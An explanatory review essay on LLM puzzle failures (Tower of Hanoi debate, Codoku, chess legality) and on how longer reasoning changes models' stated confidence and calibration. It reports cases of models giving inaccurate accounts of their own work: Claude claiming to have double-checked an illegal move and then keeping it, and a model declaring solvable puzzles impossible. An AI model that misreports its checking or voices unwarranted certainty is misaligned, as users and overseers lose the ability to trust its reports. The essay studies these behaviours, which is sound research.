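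The prompt may have encouraged this, because it told the models to think the puzzle through but "keep the reasoning compact". The results therefore don't show how the models would have done if they had thought for as long as possible. Some of the errors are also debatable. One riddle that every model failed describes something that is "gone before you know it" but goes "on and on". The accepted answer is pi, a pun on "pie". GPT-6.1 Sol answered "Time", which many people would consider just as good. An author familiar with the website estimates that about 5% of its puzzles have more than one valid answer.

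On about 40 puzzles that came with hints from their own authors, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55.3% with the hints and 44.7% without, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 50.0% with them and 35.0% without. The models had no token limit in either condition, so some of the failures without hints seem to have come from a missing idea rather than a lack of tokens.

Chess Puzzles forces a final answer when a model runs out of tokens, but this benchmark did so when a reply didn't end with a line in the required format. The software showed the model the end of its reply, told it that its attempt "was cut off", and demanded an answer. Grok 4.7 got this second request on 141 of the 235 puzzles it answered, although nothing had cut it off.

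### Running out of time and giving a wrong solution

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Codoku*, found almost the opposite, with many unfinished attempts and very few wrong solutions. A codoku, short for "code sudoku", is a computer program with many of its variable names, numbers and operators blanked out. The solver must fill every blank so that the program follows a prescribed path and returns the prescribed values, using each number in a list exactly as often as the list requires. One toy example has 16,200 possible fillings, of which six are valid. The small puzzles in the benchmark have around 10⁷² possible fillings on average.

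Five models tried 300 puzzles each. They worked as coding agents, so they could run programs and use the official checker as often as they liked. Each attempt had a budget of one hour, $15 and 128 requests to the model. The 1,500 runs ended as follows:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Solved | 624 |
| Unsolved, with no candidate solution | 815 |
| Unsolved, with a candidate that failed a check | 61 |

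Only 7% of the unsuccessful runs left a wrong solution, and some of those were probably drafts still unfinished when time ran out. The share is probably so low because an agent that can test its solution with a checker has little reason to submit one that fails, whereas a model answering a riddle has to judge for itself when to stop. In 21 of the 61 failed candidates, the agent broke one of the most basic rules by putting the wrong kind of item in a blank or changing code outside the blanks. In another 26, the program took the wrong path.

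Li and colleagues also tested whether the agents just needed more time. When they doubled all three budgets for GPT-5.6 Sol on large puzzles, it solved eight more, but 40 still ran past the new limit of two hours. With its reasoning effort raised to extra-high, it solved 11 more, and 23 ran out of time. Li and colleagues report that these tests covered 54 puzzles, but in their main results 54 is the number of large puzzles that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved and 46 the number it hadn't, so the success rates are uncertain. Either way, doubling the budget left most of the failures unsolved. But most of the agents were still working when the time ran out, so they might have solved more puzzles with no limit.

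### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The argument over whether failures like these come from limits on output or limits on reasoning became prominent in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They wanted problems whose difficulty they could increase step by step without changing the rules, and chose four puzzles:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
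- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space. With *n* of each colour, this takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one top block at a time.

The researchers wrote a simulator for each puzzle that checks every move, so they could find exactly where a solution went wrong. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Claude and the DeepSeek models could generate up to 64,000 tokens, and each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times.

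On the easiest puzzles, the models without thinking did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the model and the puzzle, every model's accuracy collapsed to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy collapsed at about the same size even when the prompt included the algorithm and the models only had to carry it out.

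The models used more thinking tokens as the puzzles got harder, but near the point of collapse they unexpectedly began to use fewer, although they had plenty left. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a basic limit on how reasoning models use extra thinking.

They then extracted every solution that Claude considered in its chain of thought and ran it through the simulators. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it usually worked through wrong solutions before reaching a correct one. On the hardest puzzles, it found no correct solution and often stayed with an early wrong one for the rest of its thinking.

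### The replies

Critics mainly objected that the answers were too long for the models to write out, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the models should have had tools.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, raised the first two within days. (Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.) An early version of the reply assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves again at every step, which would make 6 or 7 disks the most that fit into 64,000 tokens. That is close to where accuracy collapsed. But readers pointed out that models write the list only once, and the corrected version allows about ten tokens per move. Setting its estimate beside the errors that *The Illusion of Thinking* reports gives a different picture:

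| Disks | Moves needed | Tokens for the list | Typical first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | Almost none (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Around move 40 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Around move 100 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Before move 50 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Too long for 64,000 tokens |

The limit rules out only puzzles with 13 or more disks, which Shojaee and colleagues removed in a later revision. Lawsen replies that models cut long answers short by choice, and cites one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". This could explain an incomplete list, and perhaps the decline in thinking as well, but not a wrong move less than a sixth of the way through a 255-move solution.

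Long answers also give errors more chances to occur. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) point out in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* that a model with a 99.99% chance of getting each move right would complete 13 disks without an error only 44% of the time. They wanted the accuracy curves compared with such a baseline. A constant error rate doesn't fit the results very well, though. A first error around move 40 suggests an error rate of about 1 in 40 per move. At that rate, a model would almost never complete 255 moves without an error (0.975²⁵⁵ ≈ 0.2%), but it would also complete 5 disks only about 46% of the time (0.975³¹), where Claude was almost perfect. A constant error rate also doesn't explain why the first error came earlier at 12 disks than at 10.

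Two later experiments shortened the answers. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the last one had reached. Gemini still began to fail at around 8 disks, in ten trials at each size. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, let models make one move at a time in a simulator that blocked invalid moves and reported the new position. Accuracy collapsed at a smaller size than when the models wrote the whole solution at once, because they kept returning to earlier positions. But the simulator experiment used the versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek without extended reasoning, and each result comes from a single run. The Gemini result is therefore more relevant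 to reasoning models, and it suggests that output length wasn't the main problem at 8 disks.

The objection about unsolvable puzzles was right. With a boat for three people, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original study counted models as wrong for failing to solve it. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases and replied that most models had already collapsed at three pairs, which need only 11 moves. Not all reasoning models shared this weakness. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a boat for two, and with a boat for four it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

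Tools changed the results most. Lawsen asked several models to write a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for firm statistics. Khan and colleagues gave o4-mini a Python interpreter and a River Crossing puzzle with 20 pairs. The model's first method failed in a simulation it ran, so it tested another and solved the puzzle. Without the interpreter, the same model had failed at five pairs and had sometimes declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". Khan and colleagues write that it did so "confidently", but they don't report any confidence level stated by the model.

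Shojaee and colleagues reply that the programs are well known and probably in the training data, and that they wanted to test whether models can carry out the steps themselves. A model that can write the program clearly has the method, and a user who wants the puzzle solved is better off letting it run the program. But these models still didn't reliably follow the method for 255 moves, which matters for long tasks that a program can't do.

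These experiments used models from 2025, so 8 disks may not be the limit for current ones. Some newer models also don't think less as problems grow. GPT-5.2, for example, thought longer on longer lists in the majority-value experiments described earlier. When *Codoku* gave 2026 models harder puzzles and a full set of tools, they mostly wrote their own searches and worked out values algebraically, and the best model solved 63% of the puzzles.

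### What an illegal answer adds

An illegal answer is more surprising than an ordinary wrong one, because the model could have rejected it without solving the puzzle. Finding the best move in a chess position can require looking many moves ahead. To check that an ordinary move is legal, a player only needs to see that the right piece is on the starting square, that it can reach the target square, and that the move doesn't leave the player's own king in check. These checks are the same however hard it is to find the best move.

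What we can infer from an illegal answer depends on its length. To write out 255 moves of Tower of Hanoi, a model has to keep track of every disk. It has much less opportunity to lose track when it gives a single chess move from a position in the prompt, but it can still misread the board, and a check based on the same misreading won't catch an illegal move.

The essay *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved a piece into an occupied square in a sliding puzzle, despite writing in its chain of thought that it had double-checked its solution several times. When the author asked about the move, Claude described it differently but kept it. Four other models slid pieces diagonally, and admitted that this was against the rules only when the author pointed it out. In another chat, after the author asked how to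 approach such puzzles in general, Claude wrote a program that found the correct solution in 15 moves. These are single conversations with models from early 2025, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested legality on a much larger scale, using three sets of 500 positions. The first set contains familiar positions, each of which occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. For the second, the researchers played ten random moves for each side and kept only positions missing from the database. For the third, they placed both kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random, creating positions that hardly ever arise in real games.

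Every model tested, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, made illegal chess moves far more often as the positions became less familiar. In the least familiar positions, models with little or no reasoning played about as badly as a program that picks legal moves at random. Part of their low score comes from illegal moves, which count as heavily as getting checkmated and which the random program never makes. More reasoning improved GPT-5's play, but each extra token helped less in unfamiliar positions.

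Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their strongest evidence that models fail to generalise, since a model that applied the rules reliably would do so on any board. That is reasonable, with two reservations. Random positions probably put a king in check more often than standard openings do, and a player in check has few legal moves, so legal moves may be harder to find. Also, only GPT-5 was tested with a moderate amount of reasoning. The other recent models ran at their lowest settings, so the experiment is better evidence about quick answers than about answers after long reasoning.

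A forced final answer in Chess Puzzles is also a quick answer, and the random opening moves make the positions unfamiliar. Illegal moves might therefore be more common among the forced answers, but the score can't show this, because an illegal move and a sound second-best move both get zero. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026), a similar benchmark based on an undisclosed game, records a reply with no valid move in it as unanswered, but marks an illegal move as incorrect, just like a legal but inferior one.

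### What failed reruns can prove

Suppose an evaluator reruns the failed puzzles without a token limit, and the model gets most of them wrong again. Truncation can't have caused the new failures if the software also has no time limit and lets the model continue past its maximum response length. But the puzzles are a biased sample, because the evaluator chose only puzzles the model had already failed.

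If a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 50 easier puzzles and a 10% chance of solving each of 50 harder ones, it should solve about 50 of the 100. Its failures will typically be 5 of the easier puzzles and 45 of the harder ones. If it tries those 50 again under the same conditions, it should solve, on average, 4.5 of the easier ones and 4.5 of the harder ones, or 18% in total.

Because nothing about the model or its budget has changed, the 18% success rate doesn't mean that the model gets worse without a limit, even though its usual rate is 50%. Nor did lifting the limit cause the nine successes among the 50 puzzles it had previously failed. Sharma and colleagues saw this kind of change in practice when they gave GPT-6.1 Sol the same prompts twice for 209 puzzles without hints. Its accuracy hardly moved, but between 9 and 13 of its 45 failures became successes, and a similar number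 of successes became failures. An evaluator can correct for this by also rerunning the same failed puzzles under the old limit and comparing the two sets of reruns.

Small numbers are another problem. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a puzzle on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails all $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with $n$ failures at 95% confidence:

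$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

A model that solves the puzzle a quarter of the time would still fail ten attempts in a row about 1 time in 18, so ten failures don't prove that a model can't solve it. Naskręcki describes a problem from FrontierMath's hardest tier on which only one of 11 independent attempts gave the right answer. If the true success rate was 1 in 11, an evaluator who stopped after ten attempts would have had a 39% chance of seeing only failures.

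The formula also requires the attempts to be independent. Ten runs that start from the same partly finished reasoning may all inherit the same mistake, so they are much weaker evidence than ten fresh attempts. If the runs cover different puzzles, the formula gives at best a limit on the average success rate, and some puzzles could be far easier for the model than others.

None of these experiments can show whether the models had low confidence in their wrong answers. The chess, riddle and code benchmarks score only the answer or solution, and the disputes over Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing are about moves, not stated confidence. A detailed argument, a claim to have double-checked or a firm tone can sound confident, but none of them gives a probability to compare with the outcome.

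One wrong answer proves little about overconfidence, even when the model states its confidence, because a well-calibrated model is also wrong some of the time. An evaluator has to pool many answers to detect overconfidence. With 25 answers at 80% confidence, chance alone will often move the observed accuracy by 8 points in either direction, and with 100 answers by 4 points.

The pool also has to include the successes. Suppose the model in the example above outputs a confidence of 50% on every puzzle. Its average confidence matches its accuracy over all 100 puzzles. But on the reruns of its 50 failures, its confidence is still 50% and it gets only 18% right, so it looks overconfident by 32 points.

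## How stated confidence changes with longer reasoning

Two studies from 2025 pooled many answers and reached opposite conclusions about how longer reasoning affects models' stated confidence. One found that confidence becomes more accurate as models think, and the other found that it becomes inflated. Much of the disagreement is because the studies used different tasks and measured different things. On questions with a definite answer, thinking usually improves calibration, but models tend to stay overconfident. There is no good evidence that making them think past their normal stopping point helps.

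### Reasoning models and ordinary models

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built from the same base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. They used six sets of 1,000 questions. Two sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, test recall of facts. The other four contain mathematical and non-mathematical questions from two hard multiple-choice tests, SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro. They prompted the models to work out an answer, assess their confidence in it, and choose one of ten levels from "Almost no chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%).

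The researchers report that the reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons, but their full tables show a fourth exception (the fifth row below). The main tables also give identical figures for QwQ and Qwen3 with thinking switched on, so one set is presumably a copying error. When the researchers repeated the recall tests with a slightly different answer format, Qwen3 had its own figures and again did better with thinking on.

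The results for one pair, an ordinary Qwen2.5 model and a DeepSeek reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, show how the gains depend on the task:

| Question set | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, reasoning | ECE, ordinary | ECE, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (recall) | 71.8% | 72.7% | 0.129 | 0.042 |
| NonambigQA (recall) | 51.7% | 49.1% | 0.297 | 0.195 |
| SuperGPQA, mathematics | 48.5% | 59.2% | 0.230 | 0.115 |
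| SuperGPQA, other | 33.3% | 40.1% | 0.431 | 0.245 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 66.9% | 78.5% | 0.094 | 0.105 |
| MMLU-Pro, other | 56.0% | 64.6% | 0.230 | 0.039 |

On the SuperGPQA mathematics questions, accuracy rose by almost 11 points and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 0.115. Higher accuracy at the same stated confidence could account for nearly all of that fall in ECE. On the recall questions, accuracy fell or hardly changed, so the improvement in calibration must have come from changes in stated confidence. The ordinary model put more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers in the top two confidence levels. The reasoning model used a wider range but rarely stated confidence below 50%.

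The advantage also depends on how researchers ask for confidence. Both reasoning and ordinary models were worse calibrated when they had to write a probability instead of choosing a level. On NonambigQA, three of the four reasoning models tested this way no longer had a lower ECE than their ordinary counterparts, though they were still better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

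Michael and colleagues also found better calibration in reasoning models on their life-expectancy questions. Their five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037 and their six chat models 0.150, although the two groups guessed about equally well. Widening the allowed error makes these questions easier. Averaged over all the models, stated confidence was 34.2% for guesses of someone's age at death to within one year, which had a 9.6% chance of being right, and 80.5% for guesses to within 20 years, which had a 92.0% chance. The models were thus overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Confidence followed the true probability much more closely in the reasoning models, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.48 in the chat models.

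Some of this may be due to memorization. An AI judge found strong signs that DeepSeek-R1 had used specific figures from official life tables in 71.5% of its answers. But the judge found such signs in only 0.1% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's answers, and that model still had an ECE of 0.040.

On the other question sets, the reasoning models differed widely in calibration. On law-school logic questions, Claude Sonnet 3.7 stated an average confidence of 80.9% and was right 41.9% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1 stated 99.7% and was right 95.3% of the time. On reading comprehension, o3 was underconfident by 22 points. The division into chat and reasoning models is also questionable, because Gemini 2.5 Flash counted as a chat model even though it can think before answering. It scored 96.5% on the logic questions, while no other chat model scored above 39%.

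Comparisons like these can't isolate the effect of thinking, because the models differ in other ways. Even switching thinking on and off within one model family gives mixed results. In *TRAPSBench* (2026), which includes unanswerable questions about videos, thinking made one model 4 to 13 points better at declining to answer and made another worse.

### Confidence as the chain unfolds

Yoon and colleagues tracked confidence within a single run by cutting each chain of thought at every tenth of its length, ending the thinking phase there, and asking for an answer and a confidence level. They used only the recall questions, where stopping early has little effect on accuracy. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily along the chain on nearly every measure. The ordinary models mostly showed no clear trend, and a few got worse.

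In one example, researchers asked a DeepSeek model which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. It gave the right answer, Cleisthenes, each time they interrupted it. Its confidence rose when it recalled that he had created the council, dropped when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it ruled Pericles out.

This design compares each chain with itself, so the difficulty of the question can't explain the trend. To find out which parts of the reasoning mattered, the researchers removed different kinds of text from the same model's chains and asked for the answer and confidence again. These are the TriviaQA results:

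| Chain of thought | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the assessment of its own confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" or "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No chain at all | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Asking the model to reflect on its own confidence made little difference. Removing the alternatives and backtracking from its reasoning worsened calibration the most. Expected calibration error (ECE) was then slightly worse than with no reasoning chain, although accuracy didn't drop. The researchers conclude that exploring alternatives is what improves calibration.

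That is plausible, but the edit kept only the text that supported the final answer, and in the published example it also deleted expressions of doubt. The model was therefore reading a one-sided argument with no hedging, so high stated confidence was a natural response. Removing only the doubtful phrases worsened ECE less, so the alternatives probably matter apart from the expressions of doubt.

In the third row, the model without its hedges stated either 95% or 65% confidence almost every time. It became more overconfident, which raised ECE, but AUROC improved because the 95% answers were usually right and the 65% answers usually wrong.

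The content of the chain seems to matter more than its length. When Yoon and colleagues put three examples of a reasoning model's thinking in the prompt, the ordinary GLM-4 model's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029. But when they made reasoning models continue by adding "Wait," to the end of a finished chain, calibration didn't reliably improve. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise found no consistent link between changes in reasoning length and confidence. The steady improvement that Yoon and colleagues observed therefore applies up to the point where the model stops on its own. It also comes from fairly short chains, since the limit on the recall questions was 4,096 tokens.

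### Judging evidence and estimating statistics

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports the opposing result. The researchers took 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. IPCC authors label many of their statements with "low", "medium", "high" or "very high" confidence, depending on how much evidence there is and how far experts agree. The researchers removed these labels and asked models to restore them. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens.

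Without thinking, Gemini chose the right label for 41.7% of the statements. Accuracy peaked at 45.0% with a thinking budget between 64 and 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. The initial gain is only ten statements, so it could easily be chance, but the later drop of 28 statements is harder to attribute to chance.

To measure overconfidence, the researchers converted the labels to numbers from 0 (low) to 3 (very high) and compared Gemini's average with the experts'. Gemini was 6% overconfident without thinking and 21.3% overconfident with a thinking budget of 384 tokens. They also tested it on 1,053 substances and exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has classified by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. Overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens, and accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon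 as the model was allowed to think.

In this experiment, Gemini counted as overconfident if, for example, it labelled a statement "high" when the experts had labelled it "medium", even if it would have given its own label only a 30% chance of being right. Gemini wasn't asked for that probability. The experiment measured whether thinking leads a model to overrate scientific evidence, which matters to people who ask chatbots about climate change. It did not measure the gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

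The evidence is also narrower than the paper's conclusion that overconfidence keeps worsening with longer thinking. The paper tested only one model across the budgets, and the increases quoted above occurred within the first 2% of the budget range. Accuracy partly recovered at the largest budgets, so it did not decline steadily.

Web search helped far more than thinking. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 45.0% to 88.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 48.7% to 89.3%, and it reduced the overconfidence of both. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that models lack information rather than reasoning ability. But the models may simply have looked up the answers, since the IPCC reports are online and each label is printed right after its statement.

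Web search made two models' estimates less accurate in a study where the answers weren't available to look up. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked models to estimate population statistics, as analysts ask human experts to do, such as the percentage of people in Germany who are extremely high in conscientiousness. The 400 answers came from calculations on raw survey and labour-market data and didn't appear word for word in published sources. In a small test, web search raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error by 140% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%.

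The models also had to give a 95% interval for each estimate, a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The intervals contained it only 9–44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Higher effort led to wider intervals on average, but they didn't contain the true value significantly more often. The choice of model mattered more. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

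The wording of the questions may explain part of the shortfall. In survey research, a "95% confidence interval" accounts only for the error from questioning a sample instead of everyone, and it is narrow when there are hundreds of respondents. A model that gave this kind of interval would appear far too confident in its own estimate.

More reasoning effort had mixed effects on accuracy. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 70.6% at low effort to 37.3% at high effort. DeepSeek's reasoning model seemed to get worse, with its median error rising from 5.9% to 24.2%, but at low effort it used up its 2,000 thinking tokens and failed to give a usable answer on 89% of the questions. The few it did answer were mostly easy.

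### Is there a best amount of thinking?

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* proposes that calibration first improves with more thinking and then gets worse. If $B$ is the thinking budget and $B^*$ the best one, ECE follows a U-shape:

$$\frac{d\,\text{ECE}}{dB} < 0 \ \text{ for } B < B^*, \qquad \frac{d\,\text{ECE}}{dB} > 0 \ \text{ for } B > B^*$$

The explanation is that the model commits to a hypothesis early. As it adds reasoning that supports this hypothesis, its confidence keeps rising while its accuracy stays the same.

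By itself, the commitment mechanism produces a U-shaped ECE curve only if the model starts out underconfident. Suppose its first hypothesis is right on 60% of questions and it states the same confidence on all of them. As that confidence rises from 40% to 60% to 90%, ECE falls from 0.20 to 0, then rises to 0.30. If confidence starts at 70%, ECE only rises. To explain why an overconfident model's calibration would improve at first, the paper has to add that a little reasoning corrects superficial mistakes, which the commitment mechanism doesn't allow for.

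The data don't show a U-shape either. The experiment used 47 trick questions and asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that isn't a reasoning model, for four amounts of reasoning. Average confidence in this table is the sum of the published accuracy and overconfidence:

| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points | 0.044 |
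| Light | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points | 0.015 |

The reported ECE is highest with light reasoning and lowest with heavy reasoning, which is closer to an upside-down U. The paper acknowledges the mismatch and calls the result partial support. A more serious problem is that the ECE reported for heavy reasoning, 0.015, is too low. ECE can't be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy on the same answers, so it should be at least 0.245. The ECE figures must be wrong or come from different answers than the confidence and accuracy figures.

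If the other columns are right, heavy reasoning halved the model's overconfidence entirely by raising accuracy, since confidence stayed near its maximum throughout. Even then, the result is uncertain because only 42% of the responses were usable. The researchers discarded any without a readable answer and confidence figure, and a model may be more likely to leave out the figure when it is unsure. They tested the larger Llama-3.3-70B only without reasoning, so its results can't show how overconfidence changes with longer reasoning. A U-shaped relationship remains possible, but this experiment provides no evidence for one.

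### Before and after solving

Researchers can also study how reasoning affects confidence by asking the model for a confidence figure before it starts reasoning and again after it has answered. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that the model can only estimate beforehand whether it is able to solve the question, while afterwards it can estimate whether its answer is right.

Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, collected both figures from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles. The ECEs were:

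| | GPT-5.4, before | GPT-5.4, after | Claude Sonnet 4.6, before | Claude Sonnet 4.6, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.341 | 0.472 |

Solving the problem before stating confidence made almost no difference on trivia, where a model either can recall the answer or can't. It helped both models on mathematics. Claude's AUROC, which measures how well its confidence separated the problems it got right from those it got wrong, rose from 0.50 (chance) before solving to 0.79 afterwards. On logic puzzles, GPT-5.4 improved a lot and Claude got worse on both measures.

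Kale suggests that long reasoning gave Claude false certainty on the puzzles. The experiment can't test that, because it capped output at 450 tokens. Many logic puzzles take more than that to solve, so Claude may have been judging unfinished answers. The experiment compares a brief attempt with no attempt.

They do include confidence on wrong answers alone, which most studies leave out. Two annotators sorted 200 errors by cause. Where the model had made up facts, its average confidence fell from 83.7% before answering to 75.8% afterwards, which is still far too high for wrong answers.

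*Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* (Louapre, 2026) tested 11 models on the card game Eleusis, in which players work out a hidden rule, such as "colours must alternate", by seeing which cards the game accepts. Each model played 78 rounds, with Gemini 3 Flash playing at two effort levels. On every turn, the model stated its best theory of the rule and its confidence in that theory from 0 to 10. When models stated 80% confidence, their theories were often right only about 20% of the time. GPT-5.2 at high effort was the best calibrated.

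The 20% figure probably makes the models look worse than they are. A round ends when a model formally guesses the right rule, so a correct theory may count for only a turn or two, while a wrong one can count for up to 30. This way of counting also makes GPT-5.2 look better, because it waited an average of 3.5 turns before guessing when it had the right rule, and each of those turns counted as another correct theory.

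The game's only direct test of thinking length compares Gemini 3 Flash at two effort levels. At low effort it used 1,000 to 1,400 tokens per turn, and at high effort it soon passed 15,000. More thinking made the model more likely to act on the same stated confidence. When it stated 90% confidence, it made a formal guess about a third of the time at low effort and more than 60% of the time at high effort. A wrong guess loses two points and each turn of delay loses one, so guessing is worthwhile only if the theory has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. The model scored slightly higher at high effort, so the extra guessing doesn't seem to have hurt it much.

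### Certainty that rises while accuracy is flat

The clearest evidence of confidence growing without accuracy comes from token probabilities rather than stated confidence. In *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Nogueira, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran three open-weight reasoning models on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, 64 times each. They made the model give an answer every 1,000 tokens, up to about 32,000. They defined its certainty as the lowest probability of any token in that answer, so one uncertain digit made the whole answer uncertain.

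Average certainty started between 0.2 and 0.4 and climbed towards 1.0 as reasoning continued, while accuracy levelled off much earlier. A DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters reached most of its correct answers within about the first 10,000 tokens and finished with 47.7% of the problems right. By the end, its certainty was close to 1.0 for nearly all its answers, including the wrong ones.

The researchers also scored a version of this model that answered as soon as its certainty reached 0.99 and otherwise declined to answer. They published scores with several penalties for wrong answers, and from these it is possible to work out how many answers were right and wrong at different points:

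| Answers given with at least 99% certainty | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By about 11,000–12,000 tokens | 12 | 5 |
| From then until 31,000 tokens | 2 | 10 |

About 70% of the early answers were right, compared with roughly one in six of the later ones, although the model was equally certain of both. These figures are based on rounded average counts per run of 30 problems. An answer given with 99% certainty after 25,000 tokens therefore deserves much less trust than one given with the same certainty after 5,000. This doesn't prove that the extra thinking caused the errors, since harder problems take longer.

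These confidence figures are token probabilities, so they may partly reflect how often the reasoning chain has already repeated the answer. A model asked to state its confidence in words might have given a lower figure, but the experiment did not test this.

### How the conflicting results fit together

The effect of thinking on calibration depends largely on whether it makes the answers more accurate. In mathematics it often does, so overconfidence shrinks even if the model still states the same high confidence. In factual recall, accuracy barely changes, so calibration improves only if the model becomes less sure of answers it doesn't know. The reasoning models that Yoon and colleagues tested seem to have done this by considering alternatives. When a model judges how strong the evidence for a climate statement is, thinking can't supply evidence the model lacks, and the model may use the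 extra tokens to argue for the statement.

The studies also differ in what they count as correct. A trivia answer is correct if it matches a fact, while an answer in the climate test is correct if it matches the label that a group of experts agreed on when they wrote their report. Lacombe and colleagues note that such labels can change as new evidence appears. A model trained on newer research might answer "high" for a statement that the report labelled "medium", and would then be scored as overconfident.

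Longer thinking can look both better and worse, even with the same questions, answers and meaning of confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions twice. After thinking briefly, it states 70% confidence on every question and gets 60 right. After thinking longer, it states 95% confidence on every question and gets 88 right.

| | Short thinking | Long thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 88 |
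| Stated confidence | 70% | 95% |
| Overconfidence | 10 points | 7 points |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Brier score | 0.250 | 0.111 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 12 |
| Confidence on each wrong answer | 70% | 95% |

The model is better after long thinking by every standard measure in the table. Accuracy rose by 28 points and confidence by only 25, so the gap between them narrowed. But confidence on the remaining errors rose from 70% to 95%. Overconfidence therefore increased among the wrong answers even though it decreased across all answers.

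The Llama experiment may be a real case of this, if its figures are reliable. Between no reasoning and heavy reasoning, overconfidence fell by half, but average confidence rose to 98.4%. With 26% of the answers wrong, an average that high means the model's confidence on its errors averaged at least 94%. The rise isn't inevitable, since in Kale's results confidence fell on errors built on made-up facts.

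Which result matters more depends on how people use the figures. Long thinking is better for someone estimating how many of the 100 answers are right, because 95 is closer to 88 than 70 is to 60. But suppose a company has staff check every answer below 90% confidence and accepts the rest. Staff would check all 100 answers after short thinking and could catch all 40 errors, but after long thinking they would check none, and the company would accept all 12 errors.

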